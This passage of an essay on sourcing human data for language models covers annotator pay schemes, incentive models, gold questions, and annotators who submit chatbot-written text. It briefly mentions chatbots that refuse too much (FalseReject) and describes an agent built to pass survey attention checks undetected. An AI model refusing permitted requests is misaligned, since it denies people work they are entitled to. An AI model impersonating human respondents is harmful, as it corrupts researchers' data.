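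Problems arise when a task mixes the two kinds of annotation. Omni's annotators choose the answer whose conversation they would enjoy continuing, but they are not allowed to prefer an answer with the lowest score on any measure of language quality, so their choices reflect both their taste and the rule. The wording of a question can also steer annotators' judgment. In *FalseReject* (2025), which deals with chatbots that refuse too much, annotators had to say whether a blanket refusal could miss opportunities for constructive engagement, fail to give valuable guidance or overlook the educational value of an explanation. The question lists three possible drawbacks of refusing and none of answering, so "yes" is the easy reply, especially for someone in a hurry.

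Instruction bias is a defect even in prescriptive work, because the requester didn't intend it. Quoref's designers wanted questions about who or what a passage refers to, but received more than 12,000 questions asking for a name. If the dog example leads Omni's annotators to reward enthusiasm, Omni will have failed by its own standard.

Outsiders can't tell an intended pattern from an accidental one without seeing the guide. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* describes the first version as guidelines for human labelers, and Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the spec as a way to tell whether odd behaviour is deliberate or a side effect. In October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance, explaining in *An updated Model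 Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Other guides become public only through leaks. Willison (2025) discusses one that Reuters obtained, which contains more than 200 pages of Meta's rules for staff and contractors on acceptable chatbot behaviour. The rules had allowed "sensual" chats with children. Willison calls such documents some of the best documentation of how we can expect these systems to behave.

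Even when a guide is published, readers can't tell which rule led to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guidelines they applied to each item. If requesters also varied the examples, as Parmar and colleagues recommend, and recorded which ones each annotator saw, they could directly measure how much annotators copied the examples.

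## What different forms of payment do to the work

A labelling guide tells annotators what a good answer looks like, but the form of their pay affects how long they can afford to spend on one. An invented example shows how. Suppose a company pays $2 for each accepted answer, and a writer can spend either 4 or 10 minutes on a draft. Reviewers accept 85% of the 4-minute drafts and 97% of the 10-minute drafts. The writer's hourly earnings are:

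drafts per hour × share accepted × fee

At $2 per accepted draft, a writer who produces 15 quick drafts an hour and has 85% accepted earns $25.50 an hour, while one who produces 6 slow drafts and has 97% accepted earns $11.64. Improving the slow drafts further could raise that to at most $12, even if reviewers accepted all of them. Writing slowly would pay better only if reviewers rejected more than 61% of the quick drafts.

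Other payment terms give different results. For the bonus in the table, suppose reviewers rate 10% of the quick drafts and 60% of the slow ones as excellent.

| Terms | Hourly earnings, 4-minute drafts | Hourly earnings, 10-minute drafts |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per accepted answer | $25.50 | $11.64 |
| $20 an hour | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| $2 per accepted answer, plus $8 if it is excellent | $37.50 | $40.44 |
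| $2 per accepted answer, but each rejection costs $8 in future work | $7.50 | $10.20 |

An hourly wage removes the reason to hurry, but it doesn't give workers a reason to take care. If the company sets a target time for each task and won't pay for more, the wage becomes a fixed fee per task and workers have a reason to hurry again. The retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed was in roughly that position as her target time shrank.

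Bonuses and rejections have to be large before slow drafts pay the writer better than quick ones. The bonus must exceed $6.60, more than three times the basic fee. A rejection must cost the writer about $6.70 on top of the lost fee, which is possible if it lowers a rating the writer needs to get more work.

In all of these cases except the plain hourly wage, the writer's earnings depend on what reviewers accept or admire. If reviewers like long answers, the writer will probably spend the extra six minutes making the answer longer. For a task meant to sound like conversation, the quick draft may be more natural, since few people spend ten minutes writing a reply to a neighbour.

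### Effort moves to what the employer measures

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher, for example, can spend time preparing pupils for a test or encouraging their curiosity. If the school pays for test results, time spent encouraging curiosity costs the teacher money. The teacher may work harder overall and still do less of what the school wanted.

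An employer might choose a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to incentives, because a bonus for the measured part of the work would draw effort away from the rest. But a fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of good work without a specific reward for it.

A reviewer can count demonstrations, check their facts and compare them with a rubric, but it is much harder to check whether the writer would ever have said such a thing outside work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that stronger incentives will improve accuracy and compliance, and that naturalness will suffer only where it competes with them for the writer's time.

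### When more pay improves the work

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published two experiments on pay and online work. In one, people put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, each person worked at one of three pay rates without knowing about the other two. Participants received a fixed amount per completed task and could stop whenever they liked. Higher pay led them to complete more tasks, but not more accurately. Mason and Watts suggested that the rate had changed people's idea of what the work was worth, so the better-paid workers felt no more generously treated than the others.

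The form of payment did affect quality. A quota, which pays for a completed set instead of for each item, produced better work for less money than a comparable piece rate. The example above suggests one possible reason. If the writer gets $20 only when reviewers accept all ten answers in a batch, and each answer passes or fails independently, the writer earns about $5.91 an hour with quick drafts and $8.85 with slow ones.

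Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve quality too. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into articles of 500 to 700 words and offered Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents to find them. They then randomly assigned 1,000 workers who had already accepted the job to several sets of terms. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the extra $1 unconditionally, and some got no bonus. Workers in both bonus groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper, at $0.97 per worker in total instead of $1.50.

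Half the workers in each group also learned that finding a single mistake would guarantee their 50 cents. Without a bonus, workers who had this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who did not. It seems that ordinary pay on the platform already acts as performance pay, because workers think a requester may reject poor work. Ho and colleagues express this as the benefit a worker expects from producing work of quality q:

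U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what will pass. Raising p can therefore improve the work even without a bonus, because the worker loses more if the work is rejected. Ho and colleagues think earlier studies missed this effect because the tasks in those studies were easy or because extra instructions already specified how much work was enough.

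A 5-cent bonus made little difference, but each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Bonuses that required workers to find everything others had found brought no clear benefit, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Ho and colleagues recruited workers for a second task before assigning the terms, so that a higher rate wouldn't attract different people. They randomly chose 800 and showed each of them one offer for judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical. Workers offered $1.50 gave more correct answers than those offered 50 cents, and workers offered 50 cents plus a $1 bonus for 80% accuracy did best. This is good evidence that pay can change how carefully the same kind of person works.

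The same $1 bonus had no significant effect on transcribing handwriting, where workers were already 95.2% accurate, or on transcribing short recordings of people with strong accents, where they were only 75.4% accurate. Workers who spent longer on these tasks did not get better results either. Extra attempts may not help someone who can't make out a word.

A writer who spends longer on an answer can look up a date or remove a contradiction, so a bonus should help with those tasks. More time is less likely to help someone sound the way they do when they aren't working.

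### Paying people to meet a standard they can see

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, varied pay and instructions in the same experiment. They had 307 people on Prolific judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One version of the instructions gave detailed rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on any ramp. Another gave an incomplete version of the rules, and a third said only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Half the participants could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

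| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus, all instructions combined | 80.1% |
| No bonus, all instructions combined | 78.2% |

The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among people who had the detailed rules, and those with both reached 86.7%. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, so they seem to have tried harder, but those without the rules had little idea where to direct the effort.

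Laux and colleagues conclude that clear rules improve accuracy at a lower cost than bonuses. But one of the researchers had applied the detailed rules to produce the labels that counted as correct. A participant with the general standard might reasonably have judged that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would have counted that as an error. Much of the 11-point gap may therefore exist only because some participants had been given the rules used to score the answers.

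That result is still useful for prescriptive work. In descriptive work, clear rules and a bonus could do harm, because annotators would earn more by replacing their own judgment with the requester's. Annotators in the experiment chose one of two labels, and the tasks that Ho and colleagues used also had right answers. Neither study paid people different amounts to write freely, so the results apply to demonstrations only by analogy.

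### Does pay drive out better motives?

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on pay alone can make human data worse. It assumes that good data are natural, meaning that they show how people behave in routine activities. It applies this standard to fine-tuning data as well as web text, because demonstrations should ideally come from people who are really engaged in the task. The standard is reasonable for data meant to show how people communicate, but it fits less well when a company wants a correct tax calculation or a consistent refusal policy.

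They next assume that natural, high-quality contributions come from intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or worthwhile in itself. Their examples are Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source software, where people contribute without pay. These examples show that people can do good work without pay, but not that pay would have made it worse, since unpaid contributors also choose their own topics and readers.

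Santy and colleagues argue that external rewards can weaken intrinsic motivation, an effect known as crowding out. Their main evidence is a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper and others with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some received one unexpectedly, and some received none. The children who had expected a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than the other two groups, and raters judged their pictures slightly worse. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who draws for a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason for drawing. Another is that a promised reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

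The last premise is that pay also drives out workers' interest on data platforms. In Santy and colleagues' account, workers start with both interest and financial motives. As the interest fades, companies raise rewards and tighten their controls, and workers respond by looking for shortcuts, such as having a chatbot do the task. Splitting work into tiny repetitive pieces makes this worse, because workers lose sight of its purpose.

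The drawing experiment gives this premise little support. The children in it already liked drawing, whereas few people would label 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers for fun. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, enjoying a task lowers the cost of effort, c(q), and can even make it negative. Crowding out would mean that offering money raises this cost by reducing enjoyment, but someone who never enjoyed the task has no enjoyment to lose. Research on adults is consistent with this. Laux and colleagues report that several reviews found that financial incentives improve performance on dull work, but that the reviews reached different conclusions about interesting work.

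The experiment also mainly measured how much the children drew after the rewards had stopped. A data company needs good work while it is paying, and doesn't particularly need annotators to continue in their spare time. The lower ratings for the rewarded children's pictures are more relevant, but the difference was slight. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* found little satisficing (doing just enough to get by) among long-term crowdworkers, which is some evidence against a gradual decline.

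Crowding out is more plausible for some of the experts companies now recruit. A historian who likes explaining the causes of a war might write differently with a rubric and a timer. Very small payments may also be worse than none. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough reward for correct answers improved their scores, but a very small one lowered them. A company could test for crowding out among writers by recruiting people who already answer questions in their field for pleasure, paying a random half, and comparing the answers.

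Santy and colleagues recommend collecting data from activities that people would choose anyway, such as games, and using rewards sparingly. Part of their conclusion holds even if crowding out is rare. If nobody would write a certain kind of answer without pay, then there was no natural way of writing it for pay to corrupt, but the demonstration still doesn't show what people do for their own purposes.

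### Weibo starts paying for corrections

A better test of crowding out would involve adults who were already writing without pay. The Chinese social media platform Weibo came close to providing one. Its users could attach notes to other people's posts to correct them or add context, and the platform reviewed each note before displaying it. On 7 May 2025, Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan for the first approved note on a post, with a limit of three paid notes per account per day. It could also give the note's writer the advertising revenue from a misleading post.

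Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, compared the 90 days before the change with the 90 days after. They used the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without payment:

| Daily average | Before | After | Expected without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
| Active writers | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 |
| Rated quality, 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

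The number of notes was 139.5% higher than expected. Active writers also seem to have written more each, since the averages work out to about 2.0 notes per writer per day, up from 1.4. The initial rush of new writers faded during the 90 days.

Rated quality, by contrast, followed its earlier trend almost exactly. Mason and Watts found something similar with traffic images, where payment led people to do more work of about the same quality. The steady ratings also count somewhat against crowding out, which would predict worse notes from people who had previously written for other reasons. But many of the writers were new, and if they wrote well, they could have hidden a decline among the existing ones. And because Weibo had not stopped paying, nobody could see whether people would write less once payment ended, as the children in Lepper's experiment drew less.

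The quality ratings are also crude. A small language model scored each note for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and the researchers averaged the five scores. The results don't rule out a change of about a quarter of a point in either direction. The model's average agreed fairly well with human ratings, but its relevance scores agreed only slightly better than chance. Lin and colleagues did not measure length, wording or how much the notes resembled one another, so the notes could have become more formulaic without affecting the result.

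Payment may have changed what people wrote about. Some of the 15 contributors interviewed said rewards could influence which posts they chose. One estimated that a note took three to five times as long as an ordinary post, but Weibo didn't base its rates on time. Other users complained publicly that low-effort or copied notes had an advantage. These complaints are consistent with a piece rate, which rewards faster work, but they don't show how common such notes were.

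### What a contract can check

The problem behind these schemes is that an employer can't directly observe how much care a worker chooses to take. Economists call this moral hazard. In a principal-agent model, the employer (the principal) sets the terms, and the worker (the agent) then chooses the level of effort that suits them best. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies such a model to annotators who choose between two chatbot answers.

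In their model, an annotator judges each pair of answers carefully with probability η and otherwise picks one at random. The company sees only the choices, but it can ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability (1 + cη) / 2, where c measures how clear the comparisons are. The number c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer and pₑ is the chance that the expert does.

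Suppose both chances are 60%. Then c is 0.04, and a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping coins. The company would need to check a huge number of pairs to tell the careful annotator from the coin flipper. If both chances are 95%, the careful annotator agrees about 90% of the time and the difference soon becomes obvious. For three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, judging an annotator reliably would take roughly 100 to 500 checks, even under ideal conditions. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that many checks might as well have the experts do the annotation.

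Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice. Careful annotators might change their answers on 5% of the repeated pairs, while those who choose at random would change them on 50%. This check needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. But like a repeated survey question, it misses people who are careless in a consistent way, such as those who always pick the longer answer.

The company can then pay a bonus to anyone who reaches a pass mark, or it can raise pay steadily with the score. Liu and colleagues calculate how far each scheme falls short of what the company could achieve if it saw η directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the first shortfall by a little over half and the second by three-quarters.

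A bonus for reaching a pass mark does worse than pay that rises with the score because annotators adjust to it. As the checks become more precise, annotators need less of a safety margin and can deliberately satisfice, settling closer to the pass mark. Pay that rises with the score rewards every improvement, so there is no single point at which it makes sense to stop.

These results are limited because they assume that annotators weigh money against effort and dislike risk, and that the company understands those preferences well enough to set the terms. They also treat quality as a single number, which leaves out the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, where workers neglect one aspect of the work to do better on another.

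### Gold questions and free writing

A gold question is a test item with a known answer, which the company mixes into ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by a largely overlapping team, gives two criteria for choosing these questions. The answer should be clear, because a wrong choice between two evenly matched options doesn't show how much effort the annotator made. The question should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators don't take special care with it. The team recommends using a few dozen to a hundred, since annotators can more easily defeat a system with very few.

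To find realistic gold questions, the researchers used a reward model and picked the pairs on which it was most certain. On most of six datasets, the model's choices for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the human labels over 90% of the time. The researchers then compared these questions with obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", in a test with 90 annotators on Prolific. Annotators who got every realistic gold question right did better on the remaining work than those who missed at least one, and this gap was wider than the one for the obvious checks.

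The comparison shows that realistic gold questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but not that they make anyone more careful. The questions cover only easy cases, so an annotator could pass them all by reading just closely enough to spot glaring differences, then guess on close cases. If a reward model selects the questions, annotators have an advantage when they share its biases, including any bias toward padded answers.

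Free writing is harder still to check, because a request such as one for advice about a difficult neighbour has no known answer to compare with. Asking twice doesn't help either, since a thoughtful writer may give two different good answers while a careless one pastes in the first again. The golden-questions paper extends its model to written demonstrations by assuming that some function r(s, z) can score an answer z to a prompt s, and that each score varies randomly around the writer's level of effort.

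With such a function, the mathematics works much as before. In practice, the function has to be a reviewer, a rubric or another model, and the contract rewards whatever scores highly. A company can score factual accuracy reasonably well this way, but to score naturalness it also needs a sample of ordinary writing for comparison.

### Time pressure and unclear reviews

Workers describe less stable terms than those in the models. Dzieza, for example, reported shrinking time targets and sudden pay cuts. Laux and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation which found that Kenyan workers labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI's safety system earned less than $2 an hour. They also cite a survey in which people who label medical images named unclear instructions as the greatest cause of problems in their daily work.

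Unpredictable review causes problems even for people who aren't employees. Weibo's contributors told Lin and colleagues that some notes passed within four or five minutes while others waited much longer, and that they often got no explanation when a note failed. One compared submitting a note to "buying a lottery ticket". Contributors guessed that the wording, the timing or the sensitivity of the topic had counted against them. One with access to customer support got an explanation for a failed note and changed the kinds of posts he corrected.

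Uncertainty doesn't always reduce effort. In the proofreading experiment, some workers could earn the bonus by finding five mistakes, and others by finding 25% of what their fellow workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so 25% came to five at most, but the workers didn't know the total. Those with the vaguer target found 1.9 more mistakes on average, possibly because they thought they needed more than five.

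Proofreaders can only put extra effort into finding mistakes, but writers can put it into guessing what the reviewer wants. An annotator whose answer is rejected without a reason has little guidance except the answers that passed, so the safest next answer may be one that closely resembles them.

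## Annotators who have a language model do the writing

A writer who has to guess what a reviewer wants can ask a chatbot instead and get a tidy, complete answer in seconds. The motive may be the same as for any other shortcut, but other shortcuts normally produce worse answers that are still evidence of something people do. The crowdworker who wrote that the woman with the bamboo sticks was not taking money for them at least showed how a person contradicts a caption. A chatbot's answer can score higher than a hurried person's on every measure the requester uses without being evidence of how people write.

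Let H be the distribution of answers that annotators write themselves, M the distribution of a chatbot's answers to the same prompts, and a the share of answers that annotators take straight from the chatbot. The imitation target is then a mixture:

Q = (1 − a) · H + a · M

Ordinary quality control doesn't remove the chatbot's answers. If reviewers prefer them, they will make up an even larger share of the accepted data than of the submissions. Survey researchers face the same problem. For two decades they took careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that they no longer can.

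### Two experiments in 2023

The first measurement came about six months after the release of ChatGPT. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) repeated a 2019 task in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised abstracts from a medical journal. The original study was about what information gets lost when people pass it on, so the summaries had to be written by people. In the repeat, workers earned $1 for a summary of about 100 words, and 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries.

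To find the machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from 2019 and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT had written from the task's instructions. The classifier was right 97% of the time on abstracts it had not seen in training. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%, which produced the published estimate of 33–46%. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

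The researchers had also logged every keystroke, which gave them a separate way to check the classifier. Only five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Pasting alone was weak evidence of machine writing, because many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract. But of the 13 pasted summaries that had almost no text in common with the abstract, the stricter version of the classifier labelled 10 as machine-written.

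Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, moved the task to Prolific that July. In a first group of 168 people, who received no instructions about chatbots, they estimated that 33% to 35% of summaries were machine-written. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked people to use their own words or told them directly not to use a language model. Some also made it harder to use one, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the estimated share of machine-written summaries:

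| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut the share by a little over 40%. Each measure had a much smaller effect alone, and asking people to use their own words, with no obstacle, had no measurable effect.

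The machine-written summaries were much more alike than the human ones, scoring 45.6% on a measure of uniformity against 27.1%. They also kept more of the abstract's essential keywords (40.1% against 31.2%), and the 2019 study had found that keyword retention closely tracked people's judgments of quality. They would therefore have pleased a requester who wanted good summaries, but they were useless for studying what people leave out.

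Among the summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those by people who had received the direct request not to use a chatbot kept fewer keywords. The researchers take this as a sign that such requests can lower quality. But the classifier may have missed some machine-written summaries, in which case a request that discouraged them would lower the average even if nobody wrote any worse.

### How such estimates go wrong

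A classifier makes two kinds of error, and both affect the estimate. If it catches a share s of the machine-written texts and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, and p is the true share of machine-written texts, the share it flags is

F = p · s + (1 − p) · f

which gives p = (F − f) / (s − f). Suppose it flags 33% of summaries. With s at 98% and f at 1%, the true share is also 33%. If it wrongly flags 10% of human summaries, the true share falls to 26%. If it flags only 1% of those but catches just 70% of the machine-written ones, the true share rises to 46%.

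Researchers can measure s and f on texts whose origin they know, but the workers' texts may differ from those. The classifiers in both experiments were trained on unedited OpenAI output, so they might miss a summary that a worker had reworded or generated with another company's model. The human-written training examples all predated ChatGPT. If people have since picked up phrases from chatbots, a classifier of this kind will flag some texts that people wrote themselves.

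Copying and pasting is also an unreliable sign that someone used a language model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. One answer contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", so it almost certainly came from a language model. Other participants may only have looked up a word or moved a sentence of their own.

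Asking people whether they used a language model is easy but gives inconsistent results. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they use language models to answer open-ended questions, a figure that is now widely cited. In the second summarisation experiment, only 11 of the 31 people caught by the strictest checks admitted using one, while another 31 admitted it without having triggered those checks.

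Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so it probably attracts more chatbot use than a question about someone's own life. An estimate of chatbot use on one task doesn't carry over to another, even on the same platform.

### Measurements since 2025

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more typical survey, on privacy and drones, in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when a participant copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or reported using AI. At least one of these applied to 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is well below those from 2023, but the task had changed, so the drop isn't evidence that participants there had become more scrupulous.

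The answers suspected of coming from chatbots differed in content as well as style. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, suspected chatbot users wrote a median of 31 words and raised four themes, while the others wrote 12 words and raised one. But only 11.1% of the suspected users wanted their data deleted, compared with 29.6% of the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants.

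On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers of the kind seen before language models, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. When they couldn't paste, some workers went back to satisficing rather than writing with care.

Software can now also take a whole survey without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gives itself an age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers and types letter by letter, with mistakes. It failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks. Its answers can include misspellings, so bad spelling is no longer a sign of a human writer. Playing a Democrat who had not finished high school, it wrote, "I wanna help fight climate change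 so kids dont get sick from polution".

Westwood showed that such an agent can work but did not show that people were using one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the debate has not distinguished between people who get help from a model, agents that someone directs to a single survey, and agents that maintain accounts on a platform by themselves. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The distinction is still sound, because evidence about agents is of little use for estimating how many people get help from a model.

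The evidence so far suggests that AI agents are rare outside Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* detected them in 11% to 16% of responses there and in at most 1% elsewhere. Even the ones it detected behaved more like old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific paid for the study and supplied its detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't examine the detector.

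*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), an academic audit of seven platforms, produced a similar ranking. The researchers first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific and 41% among people recruited from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon has since closed to new customers. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1.

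Those costs deter people from using an agent on a survey that pays little, but they would not deter a specialist who is paid for several hours of writing, because $6 for an agent would be small compared with the pay. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers. For demonstrations this is the more worrying gap, because an annotator can log in, pass every identity check and still paste in text that a model wrote.

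### Bans and dismissals at data companies

Data companies do find annotators using chatbots. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September 2026 article for 404 Media, that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using them. One contractor said people were dismissed for it "all the time". Another, who had been dismissed, admitted using AI and said they had needed "a little boost" in work that gave them no joy. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

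These accounts show that the practice occurs on professional projects, including some with more than 10,000 contractors. But they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because dismissals include only the people reviewers caught.

Reviewers have to catch these annotators largely by eye. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools are unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern and not explain their suspicions to the annotator, who could then hide the signs. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as frequent dashes, and very fast work.

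Speed may be a poor clue to chatbot use. Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took a median of about 10 minutes, against 6 for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Researchers still rely on speed. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed machine-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign.

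Policing annotators by their style can change how they write. An annotator who has heard that dashes look suspicious will stop using them, and one whose natural style is polished and formal may roughen it to be safe. Rilla and colleagues expect participants in online studies to start avoiding phrases that sound like a chatbot. These efforts to look human would then add a new artifact to the data.

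### A model's style returns to its training data

If machine-written answers get past the reviewers, the next model learns from them, and annotators may then use that model to write more answers. A writing habit may or may not grow stronger as this cycle repeats, depending on what happens at each step.

Suppose 10% of the answers people write themselves end with an offer of further help, compared with 90% of a chatbot's answers, and annotators take 30% of their answers from the chatbot. The offer then appears in 34% of the dataset, and a new model that matches the data exactly will make it 34% of the time. If annotators take 30% of the next dataset from the new model, the share falls to 17%, and repeating the process lowers it to 12%. The share moves towards 10% because people still write the other 70% of each dataset themselves.

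The outcome changes if later training makes the habit more common. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, training on a reward model adds the offer to half the answers that lack one. The habit then settles at about 26% of the data and 63% of the models' answers. If annotators took every answer from the model, nothing would offset this increase, and the offer would eventually appear in every answer.

Researchers have good evidence for some parts of this loop, namely that annotators use chatbots, that the resulting text is more uniform, and that fine-tuning teaches a model the habits in its demonstrations. Some machine-written text also stays in datasets after researchers notice it. Six of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had included them without special treatment. The loop could plausibly exaggerate these habits too, because reward models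 tend to favour padded answers.

How much this matters for commercial chatbots is conjecture, because companies don't publish how much of their "human" data annotators took from a model, or from which model. Veselovsky and colleagues cite experiments by Ilia Shumailov and others in which models trained on generated text lost the rarer parts of the original data, a process known as model collapse. A company that mixes in fresh human writing and discards bad answers may avoid the worst of this collapse. Developers also train on model-written answers deliberately, as Meta did for Llama 2's safety training. They then know which answers came from a model and can limit their share, which they can't do with model-written answers they bought as human writing.

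The loop can also happen more slowly, without annotators pasting in a chatbot's text. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT came out. If annotators who write every word themselves have picked up a chatbot's phrasing, H moves towards M, and the human-written part of the data counteracts the loop less than in the example.

### If assisted writing is now ordinary writing

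One objection to banning chatbots is that it makes the data less natural. More than a billion people use language models every week, many of them for help with writing, so emails drafted with a chatbot are now ordinary. A dataset meant to represent today's emails should include some of them to be ecologically valid. Many researchers partly agree. Of the 120 who told Velutharambath and colleagues when crowdworkers may use a model, 61 would allow some use, most often to correct grammar or polish the language, while 14 ruled it out entirely.

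Even when a language model is asked only to polish a text, it can change what the writer meant. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready. A model told to fix only the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. Across the essays, the models' revisions shifted the meaning further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged them to do more than correct grammar, and the students had no chance to reject the changes.

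Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Those who had it write much of the essay were considerably more likely to end up neutral, and more of them said the essay was not in their own voice. Participants chose how much to use it, so the neutrality may be because people without firm opinions were more willing to let the chatbot write. But the complaints about voice are a reason not to assume that all assisted writing is what the person would have said.

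The reply fails altogether for an annotator who pastes in the prompt and submits whatever comes back. Someone who has a chatbot write an entire email to a landlord still has a broken boiler, supplies the facts, decides that the draft will do, and has to live with the landlord's answer. The annotator has no boiler and may not have read the draft. Replacing this annotator with another who does the same thing would leave the distribution of answers unchanged:

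P(answer | prompt, writer) = M(answer | prompt)

The developer could have got the same answer for much less money by asking the chatbot directly. It might be a good answer to train on, but it isn't evidence of how anyone communicates.

In cases between these, what the data represents depends on how the annotator used the model. Someone who generates three answers and submits the best has made a comparison, although the dataset will record it as a demonstration. Someone who writes a rough draft and has a chatbot smooth it has supplied the content but perhaps not the tone. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that requesters who allow such help should record which tool people used, what they used it for and how heavily they relied on it. If requesters also kept the first draft, a developer could choose whether to train on the person's own words or the polished version.

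## Writing by people who are not paid for it

If payment is the main reason that task writing differs from ordinary writing, the differences should shrink when people write without pay. Several large datasets allow a rough test, but their contributors had other incentives that can also affect the writing, such as leaderboard points, a company contest, other users' votes or free use of a chatbot.

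### Volunteers and employees

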